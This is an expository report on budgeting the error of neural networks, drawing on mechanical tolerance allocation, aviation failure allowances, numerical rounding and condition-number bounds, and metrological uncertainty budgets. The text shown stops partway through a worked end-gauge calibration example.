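# Can Neural Network Error Be Budgeted?

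## What an error budget is

An error budget is a total allowance for error, divided among listed sources by a stated rule for combining them. Engineers draw one up for machine tools, instruments and aircraft before there is anything to test, and use it to decide where precision is worth paying for. Scientists use a similar tool, the uncertainty budget, to account for the doubt in a result they already have. Neural networks now supply results for many of the same purposes. They are programs whose behaviour comes from fitting large sets of numbers to examples rather than from written rules. Whether anyone can budget their error in the same way depends on what a budget requires, and a small mechanical example shows most of those requirements.

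In *Minimum-Cost Tolerance Allocation*, Chase analyzes a one-way clutch of the kind found in lawn mower starters. Springs push rollers into a wedge-shaped gap between a hub and a ring, so that the rollers bind when the hub turns one way and slip when it turns the other. The clutch works properly only if the angle at which the rollers meet the ring stays within 1.0 degree of its nominal 7.0 degrees. Three dimensions affect that angle, and each is slightly off when the parts are made. Chase uses the geometry to calculate how far the angle moves for a small change in each dimension, which converts tolerances in inches into shares of the permitted 1.0 degree.

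| Source | Tolerance (inches) | Shift in angle per 0.001 inch | Share of the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub width | ±0.0040 | 0.152° | 0.607° |
| Roller radius | ±0.0004 | 0.604° | 0.242° |
| Ring diameter | ±0.0008 | 0.151° | 0.120° |
| Total, if all three err in the worst direction | | | 0.969° |

The design passes with 0.03 degrees to spare. The rollers have the tightest tolerance of the three parts but use twice as much of the allowance as the ring, because the angle is four times as sensitive to them. An outside vendor supplies the rollers, so Chase can adjust only the hub and the ring. Both can be loosened by about 4 percent. Suppose a customer then asks for 0.9 degrees instead of 1.0. Tightening the hub by 11 percent would be enough, and the milling machine can easily hold that tolerance. Tightening the ring instead would mean cutting its tolerance by more than half, which is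 past the limit of the grinding process. The engineer can therefore tell, before any parts are made, that the money should go toward a more precise hub.

Software operators also use "error budget" to mean permitted downtime. In Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, the budget is the amount of failure that the reliability target allows, so a target of 99.9 percent permits 1,000 failed requests in a million. *Understanding error budget overspend* (Hilton, Warner and Bramley, 2018) expresses the same target as 43 minutes of downtime every 30 days. This kind of budget is a single total that a team uses up as failures happen. It is not divided among sources and has no rule for combining them. This report uses the term in a different sense.

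### Error and uncertainty

Error is the difference between an output and the correct value or, for answers that are simply right or wrong, the fact of being wrong. Uncertainty is a measure of how far the correct value could reasonably be from the stated one. The standard reference on the distinction is JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), which a joint committee of international bodies maintains as a guide for metrology, the science of measurement. It describes error as an idealised concept that nobody can know exactly. A result with a large uncertainty may happen to be very close to the correct value, and a small uncertainty does not guarantee a small error, because whoever evaluated it may have overlooked something. For example, if a scale reads 200 grams heavy, ten weighings of the same parcel will agree closely, but all of them will be about 200 grams too high.

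JCGM lets a laboratory speak of determining an error in one situation, as when it tests a shop scale against mass standards far more accurate than the scale. The uncertainty of the standards is then too small to matter, so the discrepancy is, for practical purposes, the scale's error. Testing a neural network on a labelled sample works the same way. The sample consists of cases with known correct answers that the developers kept out of training, so every error on it is visible. In use, the correct answer is missing, which is usually why someone asked the network. Any claim about the error of a new answer is therefore a statement of uncertainty based on cases where the error was visible, and its reliability depends largely on whether those cases are a good guide to the new one.

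Such claims also differ in form. For the clutch, the table gives a worst-case bound. No clutch built from parts within tolerance will be off by more than 0.969 degrees, apart from a small error introduced by treating the sensitivities as constant. Chase also computes the typical size of the error by treating each tolerance as three standard deviations of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, assuming the dimensions vary independently, and combining their variances. This gives 0.664 degrees for three standard deviations of the angle, or about 0.22 degrees for one. That figure and the same assumptions give a long-run failure rate of roughly six clutches in a million outside the 1.0 degree limit.

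These numbers are easy to mix up, but they rest on different assumptions. The worst-case bound assumes that no part exceeds its tolerance, while the statistical figures assume that about 27 parts in 10,000 do. A reader can't tell from the failure rate alone how large the failures are, or from the bound alone how often errors come near it.

### What a budget needs

A budget that can support decisions like Chase's needs four things:

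1. a complete list of sources;
2. a size for each source, in a form the next calculation can use;
3. a rule for combining the sizes;
4. validity for the case at hand.

The official vocabulary of metrology already covers much of this. In it, JCGM defines an uncertainty budget as a statement of an uncertainty, its components, and "their calculation and combination". A note to the definition adds the model that links inputs to result, and the covariances, which measure how much two inputs vary together.

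Completeness is the hardest of the four to verify. Frey's *Error Budgeting* calls for a systematic account of whatever may affect a machine, and JCGM's 2008 guide calls for a complete list of components with the method behind each number. But an unrecognised effect adds to the error and not to the uncertainty, so nothing in the budget shows that it is missing. The clutch table, for example, omits heat and bending under load, both of which Slocum's *Understanding and modeling errors in machines* (2000) includes among the causes of machine error. Rechecking the table would not reveal the omission, but comparing its prediction with finished clutches might. The 2008 guide accordingly calls for the model to be revised whenever observations or independent results show it to be incomplete. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) warns that omitting a source or ignoring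 dependencies between inputs can lead to wrong decisions about whether a product meets its specification.

The second requirement corresponds to what the 2008 guide calls "transferable", meaning that a laboratory should be able to use the uncertainty of one result directly as a component in the uncertainty of another. The form of the uncertainty therefore matters as much as its accuracy. If an engineer puts a maximum error bound into a formula built for standard deviations, the output, in the guide's words, "will have an ill-defined meaning", and nobody can use it in later calculations. The guide objects to deliberately generous figures on similar grounds. The next person needs the best estimate and can add their own margin, even if a padded number may feel safer to the person who issues it.

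According to the guide, the combining rule should be "internally consistent", meaning that the total should follow from the components and not depend on how anyone groups them. Simple addition meets this requirement. Adding the hub and roller first gives 0.849 degrees, and adding the ring still brings the total to 0.969. The total does depend on grouping if a firm adds worst cases within each subassembly and then combines the subassemblies statistically, by taking the square root of the sum of squares. For the same clutch, this method gives 0.86 degrees if the hub and roller form one subassembly and 0.71 degrees if the roller and ring do.

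The last requirement, validity for the case at hand, will cause most of the trouble with neural networks. JCGM's 2023 guide calls for a model "suitable for the current application". Aviation regulators are more explicit. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration circular on showing that aircraft systems are safe, accepts experience with similar equipment as support for an assumption if the manufacturer allows for differences in design, duty and environment. If nobody can validate a critical assumption, the manufacturer should build in extra conservatism or show that the conclusion hardly depends on the assumption. A clutch budget worked out for one milling process has to meet the same requirement when the factory changes its machines.

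### Adding worst cases and adding probabilities

Worst-case addition, the rule in the clutch table, supposes that every source sits at its limit and pushes in the harmful direction. If source *i* has tolerance *tᵢ* and the result shifts by *sᵢ* per unit of it, then for small deviations

|total error| ≤ |s₁|t₁ + |s₂|t₂ + … + |sₙ|tₙ.

A designer can apply the rule without knowing how often errors occur or whether they occur together, but the rule is pessimistic. Chase estimates what this pessimism costs for another assembly, a shaft in a housing whose end clearance may vary by 0.015 inches. Seven dimensions contribute to that variation, and their initial tolerances add up to 0.0245 inches. A designer who uses worst-case addition must therefore tighten the tolerances, which raises the modelled cost from $9.34 to $11.07 an assembly. Combining them statistically lets the designer loosen them instead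 and lowers the cost to $8.06, but about 27 assemblies in 10,000 will then miss the specification.

Many failures have no size to add. A valve sticks or it doesn't. The matching rule for probabilities is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several failures happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities,

P(A₁ or A₂ or … or Aₙ) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ).

The chance of at least one failure is never more than the sum of the individual chances, however the failures are related, because the sum double-counts cases where two failures happen together. With failures of 1, 2 and 2 percent, the chance of at least one is therefore at most 5 percent. It is 4.9 percent if the failures are independent and 2 percent if they overlap as much as possible.

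Civil aviation has used this sum since Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which gave the systems an allowance of one in ten million. Because analysing every hazard together proved impractical, the regulators assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share of the allowance, one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft with three hundred such failure conditions could meet every individual limit and still reach three times the total allowance. The FAA keeps the one-in-a-billion figure because of the service record, but does not accept a calculation alone, which proves nothing if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

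Dependence between failures matters much more when their probabilities are multiplied than when they are added. In one FAA example, a catastrophe requires two failures at once, with probabilities of 5 in 100,000 and 1 in 100,000, and multiplying them gives 5 in 10 billion. This is valid only if the failures are independent, meaning that one occurring doesn't change the probability of the other. If a single fire or burst tyre can cause both, the joint probability could be as high as 1 in 100,000, which is 20,000 times larger. The FAA therefore wants separate studies of whether the assumed independence exists in practice. The same kind of study is needed when one network checks another's work and their error rates are multiplied.

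### Averages and particular cases

A bag of 100 walnuts, 5 of them rotten inside, can illustrate the remaining probabilistic terms. Someone shakes the bag well and takes out nuts one at a time. The first nut has a 5 percent chance of being rotten, and so does the second if the person hasn't opened the first. But the draws are not independent, because if the first nut turns out to be rotten, the chance for the second drops to 4 in 99, or about 4 percent. The draws would be independent if the person put each nut back and shook the bag again before the next one.

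Draws from a well-shaken bag of nuts are exchangeable even when nobody puts the nuts back. Data are exchangeable when shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged, and here any sequence of good and rotten nuts is as likely as the same sequence rearranged. Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence, and it justifies using the last twenty nuts to predict the next one. If the grocer put old stock at the bottom of the bag and fresh nuts on top, the draws are not exchangeable, and twenty good nuts from the top are little evidence about the twenty-first.

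Now suppose that 10 of the 100 nuts have cracked shells, and that 4 of the 5 rotten ones are among them. The probability of a rotten nut, averaged over the bag, is still 5 percent, but it is 40 percent for a nut with a cracked shell and about 1 percent for one with an intact shell. The 5 percent figure is correct as an average, but it understates the risk for anyone holding a cracked nut. Statisticians call the average probability marginal and the probability that takes the particular case into account conditional. The formal guarantees for neural networks can be divided in the same way. A network that errs on 5 percent of a labelled sample may err on 40 percent of some recognisable kind of question.

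When a failure matters only in one phase of flight, such as landing, the FAA tells manufacturers to evaluate the risk under those conditions rather than average it over the whole flight. This rule works because engineers can list the phases of a flight, but nobody has a comparable list for many neural network inputs.

### What counts as an error in a network's output

Some networks output a number, such as tomorrow's temperature or the load on a bridge. Their error has a sign, a size and a unit, and can be described by bounds, standard deviations and failure rates. Metrology extends easily to these networks, since JCGM's 2023 guide allows that a measurement may be essentially computational.

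Other networks output a class label, such as "benign" or "malignant" for a photograph of a mole. Labels have no measurable distance between them, so it is more useful to state the error as a probability of being wrong, and the union bound is the natural way to add up several such probabilities. Equally likely mistakes can still differ in severity. The FAA sets a separate allowance for each level of severity, from one in 100,000 flight hours for a major failure down to one in a billion for a catastrophic one. A user of a classifier could likewise allow fewer missed cancers than false alarms.

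Free text from language models is harder, as are the actions of agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by issuing commands to other software, because "correct" may have no settled meaning. Metrologists know a mild form of this problem. JCGM's 2008 guide gives the example of a sheet of material whose thickness varies from spot to spot. If the definition of its thickness doesn't specify where to measure, more than one value is correct. This creates a minimum uncertainty that no instrument can get below and that only a fuller definition can reduce. How full the definition must be depends on the accuracy someone needs. For example, the length of a steel bar needs a stated temperature when given to the nearest micrometre, but not to the nearest millimetre.

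A good summary of a contract is harder to define than the thickness of a sheet. Two competent lawyers may each write an acceptable summary and still find fault with the other's, so a budget for summaries would need a line for disagreement among judges as well as lines for the network's faults. Narrower questions reduce that disagreement. Whether the summary gives the right termination date has a yes or no answer, and errors on it behave like errors in a label. The same is true for an agent that edits a program, if "correct" means that the program passes a fixed set of tests. The budget then covers failures on the tests, and any mismatch between passing them and what the user wanted is another source of error to list.

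## Error bounds in numerical analysis

Numerical analysis is the study of how to compute approximate solutions to mathematical problems. Its error bounds often meet all four requirements of a budget, because the analyst has a written statement of the problem and knows every step the computer takes to solve it.

### Truncation and rounding

Most numerical results contain error from two sources. Truncation error comes from replacing an infinite process, such as a limit, with a finite one. Rounding error comes from storing numbers with a limited number of digits.

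The slope of a function f at x is the limit of (f(x + h) − f(x))/h as h shrinks to zero, but a program has to use a nonzero h. By Taylor's theorem, the resulting error is h/2 times the second derivative of f at some point between x and x + h. A method has order p if its error shrinks in proportion to hᵖ. For eˣ at x = 0, where the slope is exactly 1, a step of 0.1 gives 1.0517 and a step of 0.05 gives 1.0254. Halving the step roughly halves the error, so the formula is first-order. The symmetric formula (f(x + h) − f(x − h))/(2h) is second-order. Its errors for the same two steps are 0.00167 and 0.00042, so halving the step divides the error by about four.

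For rounding, analysts use what they call the standard model. If fl(a op b) is the computer's result for an addition, subtraction, multiplication, division or square root, then

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

The relative error δ differs from one operation to the next, but never exceeds the unit roundoff u, which depends only on the number format. Higham, in *Numerical Stability of Algorithms*, lists the formats now in use, including these:

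| Format | Bits | Unit roundoff u | Decimal digits, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp8 (E4M3) | 8 | 0.062 | 1 |
| bfloat16 | 16 | 0.0039 | 2 |
| fp16 (half precision) | 16 | 0.00049 | 3 |
| fp32 (single precision) | 32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 |
| fp64 (double precision) | 64 | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 16 |

The error budget for the slope of eˣ now has two terms. Truncation contributes about h/2, and rounding contributes up to u/h because dividing by h magnifies the rounding error in eʰ. In double precision, a step of 10⁻¹² makes the truncation error negligible but allows a rounding error of about 0.0001. The best step is near 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, where the two terms are equal and the total error is also about 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Even with the best h, the first-order formula loses about half the available digits, as *Error bounds for linear algebra, condition numbers, matrix norms, etc* also notes.

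### Backward error and the condition number

The error in using 1.41 as the square root of 2 is about 0.0042, but calculating it requires a more accurate root. It is easier to square 1.41, which gives 1.9881, so 1.41 is the exact square root of a number 0.6 percent smaller than 2. That 0.6 percent is the backward error, which *What Is Backward Error?* (2020) defines as the smallest change to the data that would make the computed answer exactly right. James Wilkinson developed the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, most successfully in linear algebra. Backward error suits practical work because data are seldom exact. If the 2 in this example were a measurement accurate to 1 percent, 1.41 would be as good a root as the measurement allows.

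To get from the backward error to the ordinary error (the "forward" error in this literature), the analyst needs the condition number, which measures how strongly a problem magnifies small relative changes in its data:

relative error ≲ condition number × backward error.

The condition number for square roots is one half. If 1.41 is used as the square root of 2, its backward error is about 0.6 percent, so its relative error is about 0.3 percent. The condition number is a property of the problem, while the backward error depends on how well the program solved it. By separating them, an engineer can tell whether to look for a better algorithm or better data.

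### Bounding the error of a linear system

The clearest case is a system of linear equations Ax = b, in which A is a square matrix, b is a list of numbers and x is the unknown solution. A program returns x̂, which may be wrong. Anyone can put x̂ back into the equations and calculate the residual, r = b − Ax̂, which is zero only if x̂ is right. *Conditioning of linear systems* uses the residual to derive a bound on the error in a few steps. The double bars below denote a norm, a measure of the size of a vector or matrix.

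1. Since b = Ax, the residual equals A(x − x̂).
2. Multiplying by the inverse matrix gives x − x̂ = A⁻¹r, so ‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖A⁻¹‖ ‖r‖.
3. Since b = Ax, it is also true that ‖b‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖x‖, and therefore 1/‖x‖ ≤ ‖A‖/‖b‖.
4. Multiplying the last two inequalities gives

‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ ≤ κ(A) ‖r‖ / ‖b‖, where κ(A) = ‖A‖ ‖A⁻¹‖.

The left side is the relative error, and κ(A) is the condition number of the matrix. Suppose A = [[1, 1], [1, 1.0001]], b = (2, 2.0001), and a program returns (2, 0). The maximum norm of a vector is the largest absolute value of its entries, and that of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

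- A times (2, 0) is (2, 2), so the residual is (0, 0.0001) and its norm is 0.0001.
- The norm of A is 2.0001, and so is the norm of b.
- The inverse of A is [[10001, −10000], [−10000, 10000]], with norm 20,001.
- The condition number is 2.0001 × 20,001, or about 40,004.
- The bound is 40,004 × 0.0001 / 2.0001, or about 2.

The correct solution is (1, 1). Each entry of the computed answer is off by 1, so the relative error is 1 and the bound is about twice as large as it needs to be. But the calculation used only A, b and the computed answer, so someone who didn't know the correct solution could still have learned that (2, 0) might be entirely wrong, even though it satisfies the equations to within 0.0001. If A had been the identity matrix, whose condition number is 1, the same relative residual would have guaranteed an error of at most 0.005 percent.

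The two equations describe nearly parallel lines, and (2, 0) lies on one of them and very close to the other. Systems that look less contrived have the same problem. In *Example of an ill-conditioned linear system*, the matrix entries are the fractions from 1/2 to 1/10 and every residual has magnitude 0.00001, yet the fourth unknown comes out as 26.99 instead of 7.56 and the third has the wrong sign.

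Computing the bound requires only a rough estimate of the size of A's inverse, not the inverse itself, which would already give the solution when multiplied by b. If the estimate is too large by a factor of two, so is the bound. The lecture notes *Relaxation Techniques for Solving Linear Systems* estimate the condition number from a second solve. Their example has three unknowns, all equal to 1, and five-digit arithmetic gives 1.2001, 0.99991 and 0.92538. Solving the system again with the residual in place of b gives −0.20008, 0.00009 and 0.07461, which is almost exactly the correction needed. The size of the correction implies a condition number of about 16,700. An estimate like this takes little computation and is usually good enough, though it isn't a proof.

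An engineer can also use the bound to choose a number format before solving anything, much as Chase chose tolerances before anyone made a clutch. A carefully written program can often keep the backward error near u, which limits the relative error to about u times κ(A). For the two-equation example, that limit is about 0.2 percent in single precision and 4 parts in a trillion in double precision.

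### Interval arithmetic

Calculating an error bound also involves rounding. Interval arithmetic accounts for this by storing a lower and an upper limit for every number, always rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. With three significant digits, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and multiplying by 3 gives 0.999 to 1.01. This interval is guaranteed to contain the exact answer, 1, without any assumption about how rounding errors are distributed.

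However, the intervals can grow far wider than the errors. If x is between 1 and 2, interval arithmetic computes x − x as the interval from −1 to 1, because it treats the two appearances of x as unrelated. Over a long calculation, the intervals can become too wide to be useful, so the method works best for short calculations on which a proof depends. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) mentions it as one way to keep a verification program's own rounding from invalidating its results.

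### From n to the square root of n

Worst-case bounds also become pessimistic when calculations are long. An inner product multiplies two lists of n numbers pairwise and adds up the products, and a neural network spends most of its time on such sums. In the worst case, the error relative to the sum of the products' absolute values can reach

γₙ = nu/(1 − nu), provided that nu < 1.

In half precision with n = 1,000, γₙ is about 95 percent, which guarantees practically nothing. *A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis* (Higham and Mary, 2019) reports tests in which the error at that length was only about 1 percent. Like the worst-case sum for the clutch, γₙ does not account for errors of opposite sign, which partly cancel.

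Higham and Mary turn this into a theorem by assuming that the rounding errors are independent random variables with mean zero. For a product of n factors of the form (1 + δ), they replace γₙ with

γ̃ₙ(λ) = exp(λ√n u + nu²/(1 − u)) − 1,

which is close to λ√n u when that is small. The analyst chooses λ, and the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 2 exp(−λ²(1 − u)²/2). An inner product needs n such bounds to hold at once, so Higham and Mary add up their failure probabilities with the union bound. For the half-precision example, λ = 5 gives an error of at most 8 percent with a probability of more than 99 percent.

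In practice the errors are smaller still. The theorem guarantees nothing at λ = 1, because its formula for the probability gives a negative number, but the errors exceeded the λ = 1 bound in only one of 5,000 single-precision runs with random positive numbers and one of 944 linear systems that used matrices from real applications.

The assumptions can also fail. When Higham and Mary added up 100 million positive products in single precision, the error began to outgrow the bound after about a million terms. By then the running total was so large that, after rounding, adding many of the new terms didn't change it, and the errors no longer averaged zero. In half precision this happens after only about 10,000 terms. The error also exceeds the bound for lists that repeat a single number, because the same rounding error occurs repeatedly.

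A more basic objection is that ordinary rounding isn't random. The same input produces the same errors every time, so nobody could observe the stated probability as a frequency by repeating the calculation. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) derives similar square-root bounds but acknowledges the criticism that rounding errors "apparently do not behave like random variables". One remedy is stochastic rounding, in which the computer rounds up or down at random, with the nearer number more likely. Connolly, Higham and Mary (2020), in *Stochastic Rounding and its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis*, prove that the errors then have mean zero and that earlier errors don't shift the mean of later ones, which is enough for a square-root bound. According to *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums* (2021), the square root remains a rule of thumb for ordinary rounding.

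### What these bounds take for granted

All of these results assume that the problem is written as an equation and that every operation has a known error model. Computing a residual means substituting the answer back into the equation, so there is no residual without one. Even a worst-case bound can fail without a valid error model. Higham and Mary had to set aside 25 of their real matrices because the errors exceeded the worst-case bound. Some numbers had become too small for the format to represent accurately, which the standard model doesn't allow for.

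Neural networks usually satisfy only the second half of the premise. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, the numbers fitted in training, and then applies an activation function to each result. The standard model covers the multiplication, and the activation needs only a similar limit on its rounding error. But apart from special cases, such as networks that solve differential equations, no equation defines the correct output, so there is no residual to compute when a network labels a photograph "coat".

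### Rounding error in neural networks

Analysts can still bound the difference between what the hardware outputs and what the same network would output in exact arithmetic. Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, do this with backward error. They prove that the computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. In a layer with n inputs, the relative change to each weight is at most about

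(n + ℓ/κ_φ)u,

where ℓu limits the relative rounding error of the activation function and κ_φ is that function's condition number. With 500 inputs in single precision, the first term comes to about 0.003 percent. Under assumptions like Higham and Mary's, √n replaces n, and if the weights also average zero, the term no longer grows with the width of the layer.

The backward bound treats each layer separately, so depth enters mainly through the condition number, which can be large. *LAMP* (2026) notes that worst-case rounding bounds for deep networks grow exponentially with depth, and that the rounding error at each step is easier to control than the total. Condition numbers also show where precision matters. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference* (2025) describes a method that computes a whole layer in low precision, estimates a condition number for each output, and recomputes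 only the sensitive outputs more accurately. Chase's comparison of the hub and the ring uses the same reasoning.

In *How Accurate Is Accurate Enough?*, Peng, Yu and colleagues (2026) study networks that use Bessel functions, which programs can only approximate. Given a limit on the error in the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) and in its gradient, they calculate the largest approximation error that a proven bound permits. For 5,120 saved moments of training and a limit of 0.00001, the median permitted error was about 0.0000001, but the values ranged over more than seven orders of magnitude. An error in the score of a class to which the network assigns a very low probability has little effect on the loss, and an error that shifts all the scores equally has no effect. In one of their examples, the larger of two errors meets the limit while the smaller one exceeds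 it. Any single accuracy standard would therefore be too strict at some moments or too lax at others. The guarantees don't cover floating-point rounding, and Peng and colleagues take the limit on the loss as given instead of deriving it from how well the network needs to perform its task.

A proof about arithmetic is useful only if the software carries out that arithmetic. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) studies tests for GPU kernels, the small programs that perform a network's operations on graphics processors. Most of these tests compare a kernel's output with a reference and allow a hand-picked difference. One test allowed an absolute difference of 10,000. Another allowed 0.5 and missed a memory fault that was corrupting outputs. The default tolerances of PyTorch, a widely used software library, rejected 24 percent of correct runs in one collection of kernels. Shi's tool calculates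 a separate limit for each output number from the input and the planned rounding steps. It caught 116 of 124 planted faults, while four fixed tolerances caught between 59 and 83, and it raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs on each of two GPUs. Its limits depend on stated assumptions about the hardware, which Shi could test but not prove. *TorchLean* (2026) combines proven rounding bounds for single operations into a bound for a whole network, but it also leaves unproven that the physical chip carries out the arithmetic in the proof.

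When a network chooses among options, a tiny rounding error can change the choice or have no effect. Language models write by repeatedly choosing a token (a word or part of a word) according to a list of scores. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of addition, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that this can change the chosen token when the top scores are close. If the gap between the top two scores is more than twice the bound on the rounding error in each score, rounding error cannot change the choice.

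Murray shows that a proof about a neural network can be wrong if it ignores rounding. Some verification programs certify that no image within a certain distance of a given one would receive a different label, and most of them treat the network's arithmetic as exact. Murray took a network that reads handwritten digits, added a million to every value in its last hidden layer, and had the next layer subtract the effect. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but the rounding errors grew about a million times larger. A verifier based on exact arithmetic still certified 9,549 test images, and for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image with a different label. The same search found no such failures in three normally trained networks, although the verifier had not checked rounding there either. Murray's method adds a separate bound for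 rounding.

Developers also shrink networks by storing the weights in fewer bits or deleting some weights. *Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (Li, Drummond and Duncan, 2020) bounds the largest difference between the outputs of the original network and the smaller copy over a set of inputs. If the original's output for an input is wrong, a small difference means the copy's output will be close to that wrong output.

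The other bounds in this group have the same limitation, since they all compare an output with what some version of the network would produce. Beuzeville and colleagues tested theirs on two networks that classify pictures of clothing, using double precision as a stand-in for exact arithmetic. Both networks mislabel about 10 percent of the pictures, and exact arithmetic would almost always give the same wrong label. The rounding error for those pictures may be a few parts in a million, but the error that matters to the user is the wrong label.

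Both kinds of error can be bounded if someone has written down the correct function. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) had a language model set the weights of small networks directly from written rules, without training data, which let them compare the networks with the rules themselves. They proved that a network for the 2024 US tax schedule stays within $1.90 of the correct tax for every income up to $2 million. Another network, which gives the day of the week for any date from 1600 to 2399, was at first wrong about every date because the language model had written one constant as 4 instead of 5. This mistake was unrelated to rounding, and it was found because the correct day is known for every date.

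## Uncertainty budgets in metrology

A laboratory that measures a steel block has no written function that gives the correct length, so it must use its instruments, certificates and knowledge of how steel behaves to work out how far off its result could reasonably be. Laboratories once did this in different ways. Some enlarged their uncertainty figures to be safe, and many combined random and systematic errors separately, each by its own rule. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures asked for a common method. Of the 32 national laboratories sent a questionnaire, 21 replied. Almost all of these wanted an agreed procedure, but they did not agree on which one. The effort eventually produced the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, which metrologists call the GUM and JCGM now maintains.

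### From inputs to a combined uncertainty

The measurand is the quantity that someone sets out to measure. For an end gauge, a steel block used as a reference for length, the measurand is the block's length at 20 °C. The temperature matters because a 50-millimetre block grows by about 575 nanometres with every degree of warming.

Laboratories seldom read a measurand directly off an instrument. As *An Introduction to Measurement Uncertainty* (2026) explains, they usually determine it from other quantities through a measurement model,

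Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N),

where Y is the measurand and the Xs are inputs such as readings, temperatures and reference values. JCGM allows f to be an algorithm that has no written formula, so a neural network is not ruled out by its form.

Each input needs a standard uncertainty, an uncertainty expressed as one standard deviation. In a Type A evaluation, the laboratory gets this figure from the statistics of repeated readings. If single readings scatter with standard deviation s, the mean of n independent readings has a standard uncertainty of s/√n. Type B covers every other method, including the use of certificates, handbooks and experience. For example, a handbook may give the thermal expansion coefficient of copper as 16.52 millionths per degree, with an error that should not exceed 0.40 millionths. A laboratory that knows nothing more treats all values within those limits as equally likely.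 The standard deviation of this flat distribution is its half-width divided by √3, so the standard uncertainty is 0.23 millionths.

Type B evaluation isn't necessarily less reliable than Type A. A standard deviation estimated from ten readings is itself uncertain by 24 percent, and even 50 readings only reduce that to 10 percent. The two types rest on different ideas of probability. Nobody can repeat the handbook's error and count how often it exceeds some limit, so the 0.23 expresses a degree of belief. JCGM accepts this interpretation and then treats both types identically.

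To combine the inputs, the laboratory needs a sensitivity coefficient for each one, which is the change in the result per unit change in that input. Chase's figures for the clutch, in degrees per thousandth of an inch, were sensitivity coefficients. If two inputs have small errors e₁ and e₂, the error in the result is about c₁e₁ + c₂e₂. Squaring this gives c₁²e₁² + c₂²e₂² + 2c₁c₂e₁e₂, and averaging over the possible errors gives the law of propagation of uncertainty:

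u_c² = c₁²u₁² + c₂²u₂² + 2c₁c₂u₁₂.

Here u₁ and u₂ are the standard uncertainties of the two inputs, u₁₂ is their covariance, and u_c is the combined standard uncertainty. With more inputs, the formula has one variance term for each input and one covariance term for each pair.

When the inputs are independent, the covariances are zero and the law reduces to the root of the sum of squares. Omitting nonzero covariances can cause a large error. In one of JCGM's examples, a laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against the same standard, whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. The root of the sum of squares is 0.32 ohms. But if the standard is off, all ten resistors are off in the same direction, so the correct uncertainty is 1 ohm. Neural networks trained on the same data can share errors in a similar way. Correlation can also reduce the total. In another example,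 the uncertainty of a resistance calculated from simultaneous readings of voltage, current and phase is 0.071 ohms with the correlations included and 0.195 ohms without them.

### The end gauge, line by line

JCGM's best-known worked example is the calibration of a 50-millimetre end gauge. The laboratory compares the gauge with a standard of the same nominal length, using a comparator that shows the difference d between them. If both blocks were at exactly 20 °C, the length of the gauge would be the length of the standard, lₛ, plus d. In practice the blocks are at slightly different temperatures and may expand at slightly different rates, so the model is

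l = lₛ + d − lₛ(δα·θ + αₛ·δθ).

θ is the gauge's deviation from 20 °C, αₛ is the expansion coefficient of the standard, and δα and δθ are the differences between the two blocks in expansion coefficient and temperature. The best estimate of both differences is zero, but each has an uncertainty. The components are as follows:

- **The standard.** Its certificate gives an uncertainty of 75 nanometres at three standard deviations, so the standard uncertainty is 25 nanometres.
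- **The measured difference.** Single comparisons scatter by 13 nanometres, so the mean of five has an uncertainty of 13/√5, or 5.8. The comparator's certificate adds 3.9 nanometres for random effects and 6.7 for systematic ones. The root of the sum of squares is 9.7 nanometres.
- **The difference in expansion.** The laboratory believes that the two coefficients differ by at most 1 millionth per degree. Dividing by √3 gives 0.58 millionths. The test bench is on average 0.1 degrees below 20 °C, and 50 millimetres × 0.1 × 0.58 millionths is 2.9 nanometres.
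- **The difference in temperature.** The blocks should be within 0.05 degrees of each other, which gives a standard uncertainty of 0.029 degrees. At 575 nanometres per degree, this comes to 16.6 nanometres.

| Source | Standard uncertainty in the length (nm) | Squared (nm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the standard | 25 | 625 |
| Measured difference | 9.7 | 93 |
| Difference in expansion | 2.9 | 8 |
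| Difference in temperature | 16.6 | 276 |
| Combined | 32 | 1,002 |

The certificate gives the standard's length as 50.000623 millimetres, and the mean difference is 215 nanometres. The gauge is therefore 50.000838 millimetres long, with a combined standard uncertainty of 32 nanometres.

Because the components add as squares, the largest ones dominate the total. More comparisons would reduce only the 5.8 nanometres from repeated readings, so even an unlimited number would lower the total only from 32 to 31 nanometres. A standard with half the uncertainty would lower it to 23 nanometres.

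The law of propagation is an approximation because it treats the model as linear near the estimated values. The table omits the temperature of the bench because the model multiplies it by a difference in expansion whose best estimate is zero. However, both factors are uncertain, and the product of their uncertainties adds a component of 11.7 nanometres. With this and a smaller term of the same kind, the total uncertainty is 34 nanometres.

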